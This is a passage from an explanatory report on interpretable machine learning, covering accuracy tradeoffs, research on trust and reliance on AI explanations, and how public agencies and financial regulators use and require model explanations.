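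| Customers leaving a bank | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Income | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

A simple model scores 0.015 lower than XGBoost on credit risk but 0.19 lower on gestures. XNNTab comes much closer to XGBoost on gestures but is still 0.064 behind on forest cover. The comparison doesn't include an EBM, an established additive model, so we don't know whether one would have done as well as XNNTab.

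It's also debatable whether XNNTab is "fully interpretable", as Elhadri and colleagues call it. On average, 3 features are active in each spam decision, 19 in each credit decision and 115 in each forest-cover decision. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules that give the features their meaning are post-hoc approximations. For example, one rule in the income data describes unmarried people with limited education and no large capital gains. It covers 76 per cent of the cases that strongly activate its feature, and no rule explains the rest. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete.

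### Choosing students and houses to check

Public agencies often use a model to decide where to spend limited resources. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied two such tasks. One was to find Portuguese students at risk of failing, when schools could tutor only 25 per cent of students. The other was to find houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, when tax assessors could inspect only 25 per cent of houses.

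| Task and measure | Best black box | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses: precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Precision in the top 25 per cent is the share of the selected cases that belong to the target group. Assessors would inspect 250 of every 1,000 houses, and they would find about 17 more of the expensive ones with the black box than with the readable model. The county would miss this difference if it compared only overall accuracy.

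Bell and colleagues also tested how well people understood the models. They recruited 168 people working in education and 168 in property. Each person saw one black-box model, with or without SHAP attributions, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Participants guessed each model's output for one case and picked the input that mattered most overall. Their performance on both tasks showed no statistically significant difference between black-box and readable models. They found the readable models more confusing, and many assumed that the input at the top of a decision tree was the most important.

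The study suggests that a simple structure doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model. But it doesn't show that they understood the most accurate model. XGBoost had the highest precision for houses, while the black box people saw was a random forest, whose precision of 0.78 was the same as the decision tree's. Everyone also received a ranking of the inputs by importance, which made the black box less opaque. Guessing one output is much easier than finding a fault in the model, and seeing the full structure may be more useful for finding faults.

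### Danish college admissions

*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Danish universities could best carry out a planned 10 per cent cut in admissions. The researchers trained models on students from 2006 to 2016 to predict, mainly from school grades, who would finish their degree, and tested them on students from 2017. Because all these students had been admitted, the researchers knew how many of the lowest-ranked ones graduated.

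In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random student who graduated above a random student who didn't. The last column gives the number of graduates among the 4,025 students each ranking would reject, so lower is better.

| Ranking | AUC | Graduates among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Current admission rules | 64.6% (grade average and degree programme) | 2,281 |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 1,904 |
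| Boosted trees | 68.5% | 1,890 |
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 67.4% | 1,863 |
| Transformer | 69.6% | 1,768 |

Most of the gain comes from using any model. The transformer's AUC is only 1.1 points above that of logistic regression, but it would reject 136 fewer future graduates. Nielsen and colleagues value this at 31 million dollars a year in tax revenue. The LSTM also rejects fewer graduates than logistic regression despite its lower AUC, so how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model again depends on how the researchers measure it.

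They used gradient times input to explain the transformer, but warn that such explanations may not reflect how it reaches its predictions. They expect that logistic regression could satisfy European rules on high-risk AI systems and are unsure whether a transformer could.

Nielsen and colleagues estimate that human oversight has a separate cost of 15.6 million dollars a year, though they call this figure very uncertain. They multiply the 377 graduates that logistic regression would save by 18 per cent, the share of its decisions they assume officials override, and by 230,000 dollars per graduate. The 18 per cent comes from a study of bail judges in the United States. They also assume that officials who override the model do no better than the current rules. Officials might do better if they could see which decisions were based on incomplete information, and a readable model could help them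 do so, but Nielsen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why images and text are different

In a table, somebody has already chosen meaningful inputs, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. A single pixel means very little, so a network has to combine many to recognise anything. Even detecting an edge requires comparing neighbouring pixels. If a dark pixel is −1 and a light one is 1, the product x₁ · x₂ of two neighbours is −1 when they differ, and a sum of separate pixel effects can't represent that product. This is one reason neural networks have a large advantage on images but often only a small one on tables.

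Readability also has to mean something different for images. Rudin and colleagues point out that few people would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels. Rudin instead recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. The network's score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. However, earlier layers still compute the similarities, so a person can see which two throats the network matched but not why it scored them as similar.

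For text, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the task. A sum of fixed word scores almost always agreed with Hechtlinger's network on film reviews, so an interpretable model would have lost very little accuracy. Fixed word scores would be far less useful for translation or answering questions, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same total.

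## Do explanations make people trust a model, and should they?

A doctor or loan officer who uses a model usually makes the final decision. Developers often promote explanations as a way to build trust, but trusting a model more helps only if its advice is good. An explanation that exposes a fault, such as the chest x-ray network's reliance on the word "portable", should make people trust the model less.

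### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a model's advice, and it doesn't always match trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

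Suppose a model advises two loan officers on the same 100 applications and is right on 80 of them. Each officer follows the advice 80 times.

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First officer follows | 76 | 4 |
| First officer overrules | 4 | 16 |
| Second officer follows | 64 | 16 |
| Second officer overrules | 16 | 4 |

The first officer makes 76 + 16 = 92 correct decisions and the second makes 64 + 4 = 68, although they rely on the model equally often. The second officer follows 80 per cent of the advice whether it is right or wrong, and does worse than the model would alone.

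In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured trust and reliance among doctors who diagnosed patients with the help of a simulated AI. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In later cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent when trust was higher.

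### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for computer-science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,305 records and kept 90 studies, excluding most of the others because they didn't report the necessary statistics. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent (0.20²) of the variation in trust. They describe the correlation as moderate in the abstract but weak in the results section, and "weak" seems the better description.

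The studies' results also varied a lot, and about 78 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, most of them lie between roughly 0 and 0.4, based on the reported spread. Thirty studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME, 25 used readable models, and 20 used visual methods such as integrated gradients. A designer can't tell from the average what to expect from any one of these.

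The correlation also doesn't show that explanations improve decisions. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which don't record what people did with the advice. People who already trust a system may also rate its explanations as clearer, in which case the explanations didn't cause the trust. Even if explanations raise trust, the effect on decisions depends on how well people were using the advice before. If both loan officers came to trust the model enough to always follow it, each would make 80 correct decisions, up from 68 for the second officer but down from 92 for the first.

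### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two inputs or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model looked.

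In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

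The model overpriced apartments with an unusual number of bathrooms because it didn't account for how few bedrooms they had. When it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

These experiments tested a readable model, not attributions for a neural network. The coefficients of a linear regression are also its input gradient, so a list of sensitivities might distract people in the same way, but the experiments didn't test this.

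### Data scientists and feature attributions

Technical training doesn't seem to prevent people from trusting feature attributions too much. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists tend to misuse and over-rely on explanations from tools like SHAP. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes what appears to be the same research, and reports that people tend to take SHAP's plots at face value and that data scientists are more inclined to accept an explanation that matches what they already believed about the model. This is a particular problem when they use attributions to look for mistakes, because if the model's error matches their own mistaken belief, the explanation will seem to confirm that the model is correct.

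In fact-checking, feature attributions highlight the words that most affected a model's verdict. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which these highlights did little to help people judge whether claims were true, and could lead them to follow wrong advice.

### Teams of people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

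How well people and AI performed together depended largely on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, people would have the most trouble assessing explanations on the tasks where they most need them.

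Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference in this analysis. But the analysis compares different experiments and combines many kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that every kind is useless. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

Newer evidence on generative AI is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

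The explanations may not have caused those gains, since the experiments differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems too. Explanations can also produce such a gain without making people better at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will improve the average result.

### Written explanations and evidence

Several recent experiments test explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences, instead of feature attributions. Results for one kind of explanation may not apply to the other, because a written explanation can persuade people through fluent writing and can include facts about the case, while an attribution only scores the inputs.

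Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to check eight claims each with the help of a language model, which was right on half of the claims. Participants could use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

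| Group | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

The differences between groups were not significant. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the explanations barely affected their ability to tell the two apart.

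Participants used the documents in 68 per cent of decisions, more than any other source. However, 83 per cent of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of checking the evidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the model's verdicts. This is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment didn't test how people would do without them.

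They also report that people who trusted the system more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But they report negative correlations within all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with that figure because the groups followed the system at similar rates. One of these results is probably wrong.

More persuasive explanations can lead people to follow an AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Measuring only trust or overall reliance could have made these explanations look successful.

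### Accuracy or interpretability?

People who are subject to a model's decisions may want an explanation even if it doesn't improve those decisions. For *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies. A representative American sample rated the importance of being able to understand an AI at 3.7 out of 5 on average. Participants cared most about understanding the AI for decisions such as parole and least for tasks such as organising photographs. They cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

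The preference changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite properties. On average, they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. These same conditions made them value explanations when there was no tradeoff.

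The preference for accuracy was modest. In a representative sample of 1,344 Americans, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. The question also favoured accuracy, because few people would want a medical AI that is "not at all accurate", however well it explains itself. Real choices are often closer, like the one between the Danish transformer and logistic regression, and the slider doesn't show what people would choose there. (Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict at all depends on the task, as discussed earlier.)

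People may also answer differently after they have had time to consider the options. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other settings they valued explainability at least as much, partly because an explanation can help people improve their future prospects.

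### When explanations help people catch errors

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Explanations or other changes meant to improve it had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Almost all the studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence of how doctors or judges would respond.

Whether people look carefully at the case seems to matter. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate every apartment's price before they saw the model. People who saw the model's coefficients were then no worse at correcting its errors than people who saw only its prediction. In the fourth experiment, a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms helped people correct the errors and removed any significant difference between the groups. The researchers think the coefficients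 had distracted people from the apartment itself. But seeing the coefficients didn't make people better at correcting errors in either experiment.

An explanation can help if people can compare it with something else. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they noticed errors in the AI's logic when its explanation didn't match the documents. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they could together mislead people.

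Reasons against the AI's answer can also help, especially when people trust the AI too much. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with doctors making diagnoses and other people answering science questions. When a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This made highly trusting participants 10 to 23 per cent less likely to accept wrong answers. When trust was below 5, reasons in favour of the answer made participants 13 to 31 per cent less likely to reject correct answers. Showing supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

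These explanations helped even though they could not have been faithful to how the AI reached its answers. In the main experiments, the simulated AI was right or wrong at random with a set probability, and a language model wrote the reasons separately. The reasons drew attention to facts about the patient or the question. A faithful attribution might not have this benefit, because a list of influential symptoms doesn't show a doctor which other diagnosis would fit them.

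On the science questions, simply making highly trusting participants wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. But each group had only 20 doctors or 30 other participants. The method also requires knowing how much someone trusts the system at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably predict this from people's behaviour, so a hospital would have to keep asking its doctors how much they trust the system.

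## How do policymakers and regulators use these methods?

Some public officials use these methods to learn what drives the predictions of models that inform their own decisions, such as which houses to inspect or how much to charge drivers. Others regulate banks and insurers, and require them to explain the models they use. The first group mainly needs an explanation that correctly identifies what affects outcomes in the real world, while regulators need an accurate account of how the model makes its predictions.

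### Five uses in public agencies

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) identifies five uses for explanations, based on more than a hundred projects. Its main example is a system that ranks police officers by their risk of misconduct or unjustified use of force, so that the department can offer counselling, training or different duties.

| Use | Who needs the explanation | Example from policing |
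|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | The model relies on the result of an investigation that ended after the date of the prediction |
| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior officials and regulators | A police chief checks which factors generally raise an officer's score |
| Deciding whether to intervene | Staff who act on the predictions | Internal affairs overrules a score that rests on irrelevant factors |
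| Choosing an intervention | The same staff | An officer with many high-stress callouts gets calmer duties |
| Recourse | The person affected | A flagged officer corrects wrong data or learns how to lower the score |

A global explanation can help with the first two uses, but the last three require an explanation of one person's score.

The decision whether to intervene matters because even a useful model can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of all homes contain lead hazards, compared with 30 per cent of the homes a model selects. Inspecting 300 of the selected homes would find hazards in 90, compared with 15 if inspectors chose homes at random, but the other 210 inspections would find nothing. An explanation would be valuable if it helped inspectors recognise some of those 210 homes before visiting them.

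Amarasinghe and colleagues found no well-designed study, with a real policy problem, real data and the people who would act on the results, that showed a method working for any of the five uses. The previous section's experiments on reliance are relevant to the decision to intervene, but most tested novices. Choosing an intervention is even harder, because a high attribution for stressful callouts doesn't show that calmer duties would prevent misconduct.

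### How travellers respond to prices

Transport planners want to know how many people would stop driving if it cost more. They often use a logit model, which gives each way of travelling a score V, typically a weighted sum of its cost, travel time and other attributes. The probability of choosing option k is then

p_k = exp(V_k) / Σ exp(V_j)

Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, computed the scores with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. They used a Singapore survey in which about 2,000 people chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and a self-driving car, with costs and travel times that varied between scenarios. The networks predicted people's choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a logit model.

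Planners also need the *value of time*, the amount that travellers would pay to save an hour, to judge whether a faster road or railway is worth its cost. It is a ratio of two sensitivities:

value of time = (∂p/∂time) / (∂p/∂cost)

If an extra minute of driving lowers the chance of driving by 0.9 percentage points and an extra dollar lowers it by 2 points, the implied value of travel time is 45 cents a minute, or $27 an hour. This ratio of the two sensitivities becomes very large when the sensitivity to cost is close to zero, and negative when one of them has the wrong sign.

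To test how reliable these numbers were, Wang and colleagues trained the same network 100 times on the same data. Three of the networks had similar accuracies (60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 per cent) but predicted very different responses to cost. In one, the predicted chance of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. In another, it rose sharply once the cost passed 25 dollars, where there was little training data.

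The elasticities also varied widely. The table shows how each mode's probability responds to its own cost or time. The last column gives the uncertainty of the average, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the square root of 100.

| Elasticity | Average of 100 networks | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, walking time | −5.3 | 6.9 | −6.7 to −4.0 |
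| Public transport, cost | −4.3 | 9.6 | −6.2 to −2.5 |
| Public transport, time on board | −1.6 | 9.0 | −3.4 to 0.2 |
| Driving, cost | −1.9 | 5.0 | −2.9 to −0.9 |

All the averages have the expected sign, but estimates from single networks often don't. If the elasticities follow a normal distribution, about a third of the networks would predict that higher fares attract passengers. Even 100 networks are not quite enough to determine the sign for time on board. The intervals also leave out the error from surveying only 2,000 people, because retraining on the same data can't reveal it.

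Even when averaged, the 100 networks implausibly predict that fewer people take public transport as the cost of driving rises above 20 dollars. The predicted shares of each mode were much more stable than the elasticities. On average, the networks predicted that 46.9 per cent of people would drive, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with a true share of 44.5 per cent. A planner could therefore trust these networks to describe current travel but not to predict the response to a new charge.

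For one network, the median value of time was about 27 dollars an hour, although a sizeable share of people had negative values. Wang and colleagues consider the median plausible partly because it is close to the average American wage. This is weak support because the travellers were in Singapore and the range the researchers consider plausible is wide, from 5.7 to 70 dollars.

An average over the population may also mislead a planner who needs to know how a specific group, such as low-income commuters, would respond to a toll. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a network for only part of the calculation. The network takes a person's characteristics, such as age and income, and produces that person's weights for cost and time, which an ordinary logit model then uses. Constraints can stop a higher cost from making an option more attractive to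 any group, but the size of each group's response still depends on the data. On Swiss travel data, the combined model predicted choices better than the logit models tested alongside it.

### Greenness in crop maps

Governments use crop maps made from satellite images to manage crop insurance and check that farmers follow planting rules. *Bagged Polynomial Regression* (Klosin and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) mapped seven crops near Winnipeg, Canada, using 174 inputs. Its method averages many small polynomial models, each using a random selection of the inputs. It was 99.7 per cent accurate, compared with about 99.2 per cent for the best neural networks that others had reported on the same data.

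They then examined NDVI, a vegetation index that measures how green a field is. In early July, soybeans are less developed than many other crops in the region, so a greener field is less likely to contain soybeans. The average derivative of the soybean probability with respect to NDVI was −0.575 in the polynomial models, with a standard error of 0.161. In a neural network, however, the partial dependence curve for NDVI was almost flat.

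Klosin and Vives-i-Bastida suggest that the network drew the same information from other inputs correlated with NDVI, and conclude that the flat curve gives a misleading estimate of the true marginal effect. But the curve may describe the network correctly, because changing NDVI alone should have little effect on the prediction if several other inputs also measure greenness.

The figure of −0.575 also covers only the polynomial models that include NDVI. Each model used 50 of the 174 inputs, so about 29 per cent of the models would include NDVI, and the rest don't respond to it. The average derivative over all the models would be about −0.17. An agronomist can use −0.575 to judge whether greenness distinguishes soybeans from other crops, but an auditor checking how a faulty NDVI reading would affect the map needs −0.17.

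### Forecasts at central banks

Central banks have to explain their forecasts to the public, because the right response to high inflation depends on its cause. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report to the G20 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes neural networks that divide services inflation into parts due to past inflation, expectations, the strength of the economy and foreign prices. The BIS reports that central banks' experience with machine learning has been largely positive, but that more accurate models make it harder to explain forecasts, such as a rise in inflation.

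Buckmann and Joseph (2023), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, propose three steps for analysts who have to present such a model to decision makers:

1. Compare its forecasts with those of simpler models, to see whether it is worth the extra effort.
2. Calculate Shapley values to see how much each variable contributes and what shape its effect has.
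3. Use the Shapley values in a regression to test which variables contribute significantly to the forecasts' accuracy.

They used this procedure to forecast changes in US unemployment a year ahead. Neural networks and boosted trees did better than linear models, and a small set of variables chosen by experts gave the best balance between accuracy and interpretability. The significance test gives economists a familiar way to report results, but it measures how well a variable predicts unemployment, not whether the variable causes it.

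Shapley values may still be too detailed for a central bank. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (2025), Buckmann and Potjagailo point out that they explain one prediction at a time, while policymakers want a general account of what drives inflation. A model with many interacting variables would require them to study a large number of Shapley values. Buckmann and Potjagailo recommend sorting the variables into meaningful blocks before training and adding up one function per block:

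F(x) = f₁(block 1) + f₂(block 2) + …

Variables can interact within a block but not between blocks, so analysts can read each block's contribution directly from the model. One such model of British inflation has a block for the long-run trend and separate blocks for domestic and global demand and supply. Analysts also fix the direction of some effects, so that stronger economic activity can only raise predicted inflation in a demand block and only lower it in a supply block.

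The model forecast inflation about as well as a random forest. It attributed the recent surge in British inflation to strong supply effects, some extra demand and a rising trend. But these labels depend on the assumed directions, and the model would still divide inflation into supply and demand if those assumptions were wrong. Buckmann and Potjagailo acknowledge that such constraints don't make a predictive model causal.

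### Mistaking a sensitivity for the effect of a policy

An input can predict an outcome very well even if a government couldn't use it to change that outcome. In *Interpretable Neural Networks for Panel Data Analysis in Economics*, Yang, Zheng and E (2020) used people's monthly payments into social insurance and a housing fund to predict whether they had a job in a Chinese city. The network was right 94.5 per cent of the time in a test with equal numbers of employed and unemployed people. The city could use such predictions to estimate its unemployment rate.

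The predictions are sensitive to the payments, but paying unemployed people's contributions would not give them jobs. It would only lead the network to predict that they are employed. The policy would also make the network less accurate, because payments would no longer distinguish people with jobs from those without.

A policy can also change several inputs at once. Suppose a city introduces a congestion charge that raises the cost of driving by 10 per cent. With the average cost elasticity of −1.9 from the Singapore networks, the share of people who drive would fall by about 19 per cent. But if lighter traffic also made journeys 5 per cent shorter, the elasticity of −3.2 for driving time would add back 16 per cent, leaving a fall of about 3 per cent. The 19 per cent estimate assumes that travel times stay the same, but a charge that reduces traffic would probably shorten them.

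Sensitivities are better evidence about a policy when someone deliberately varied the input. In the Singapore survey, costs differed between scenarios by design, not because travellers differed. This removes much of the confounding, although people may not do what they say they would. If prices are highest at rush hour, a network trained on records of ordinary trips might learn that expensive journeys are popular, and a planner could wrongly conclude that raising prices would increase demand.

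### What financial regulators require

Regulators worry that when models are unexplained, a bank might hold too little capital because its model underestimates the risk of its loans, or an insurer might discriminate against some customers without noticing. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, examines whether explanation methods can meet these concerns. It covers SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision.

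They list five weaknesses. Explanations can be inaccurate about the model, change sharply after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no generally accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct, and a wrong one can look plausible. These are largely the problems described in earlier sections, but they matter more here because a bank has an interest in the outcome. It can choose among methods that disagree, and may show the regulator only the explanation that makes the model look best.

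Most existing rules don't mention explainability, but they are hard to follow without it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. These typically require that:

- directors and senior managers understand a model well enough to challenge it
- developers document its theory, assumptions and limitations
- independent experts check that it is conceptually sound
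- the firm examines riskier models more closely

The last requirement makes the problem worse because models that are hard to explain count as riskier, so the rules require more explanation for them.

Models bought from other companies create further difficulties, because the seller may refuse to reveal how they work. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used. Regulators handle this differently. The US guidance from 2011 allows banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a purchased model that a firm doesn't fully understand as unfit for use. (Canada's guideline was still a draft in the review. The final version takes effect in May 2027.)

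### Accepting a less explainable model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their standards for explanations, because banning such models could prevent banks from using the ones that manage risk best. The model would have to perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, and the shortfall would have to be limited. The firm would also need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and a mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions.

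This seems reasonable for something like fraud detection, where a bank soon learns whether a model works. It is harder to apply to loans because defaults are rare in good years, so a complex model could look better for a long time and then fail in the first recession. Human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since people often follow a model's mistakes even when given an explanation. The Danish admissions study shows that oversight can also have a large downside.

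The paper suggests stricter limits on using complex models to calculate regulatory capital, the money that banks must hold against losses. Regulators could allow these models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a higher *output floor*. Under the international Basel III rules, the total risk a bank calculates with its own models can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the result from a standard formula. If the formula gives 100 million dollars and the bank's model gives 60 million, the bank has to use 72.5 million. With a floor of 85 per cent for complex models, it would have to use 85 million.

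A floor protects against a model that nobody understands, because it limits the damage from an error even if nobody finds it. But it also reduces the reward for an accurate model, and it doesn't help customers whom the model treats unfairly.

### Insurance supervisors on Shapley values and LIME

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published guidance in 2025 that names specific methods. In Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, supervisors could allow a complex system on condition that the insurer also uses tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognises their limitations. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, the insurer should consider a simpler model. It could also use complex models only to test and improve traditional ones. An insurer that can't explain a system well enough should add safeguards such as human oversight.

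The association gives an example of a SHAP explanation for a customer, in which driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. These percentages are easy to read but leave out most of what the customer needs, including which customer the comparison is with and whether driving history raised or lowered the premium. A careful driver and a reckless one could therefore receive the same explanation.

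A counterfactual explanation avoids these problems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The applicant can check this claim by applying again, but the explanation is useful only if the other inputs could realistically stay the same.

### Legal duties to explain

Laws in Europe and the United States give people some rights to an explanation but generally leave the choice of method to the company.

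Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders can find the date that applies in the current text of the Act.

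In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

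The Court's suggestion is closer to perturbation than to attribution, so a lender could follow it by rerunning its network with different data about the applicant.

In the United States, Regulation B entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific principal reasons. The official commentary allows lenders to select these reasons from a credit score in more than one way, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

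This choice of baseline can change the reason given for a refusal. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a predicted risk of 10 per cent or less, and its applicants resemble its past customers. An applicant who earns 4 and spends 3.5 has a predicted risk of 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 per cent, so the lender refuses the application.

| Points of risk from | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Applicants who just passed |
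|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Spending | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Compared with all applicants, this person does better than average on income and worse on spending, so spending is the reason for the refusal. If the comparison is instead with people who just passed, the reason is income.

### What to request with an importance chart

A transport official might receive a chart from a neural network that shows the fare as the most important influence on whether people take the bus. The official should ask for four things before using the chart to set fares.

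The analyst should choose a baseline that fits the decision and state it. An attribution measured against free travel will usually be much larger than one measured against last year's fare. If the official is considering a fare increase, the current fare is the natural baseline.

The chart should come with a list of inputs that are strongly correlated with the fare. Where fares depend on distance, the chart may give nearly all the credit to either fare or distance, so the official should ask for a joint score for the two. A joint score also prevents the official from dismissing an input because its individual curve is flat, as NDVI's is in the crop map.

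The official should then see how the chart changes when the analyst retrains the network, including both the range and the average of the results for each input. Twenty-five networks would be a reasonable start, preferably trained on different samples of the data. If the fare has a negative effect in 17 of them and a positive effect in 8, the sign is too uncertain to base a policy on. If the agency will use only one of these networks, it also needs the results for that one.

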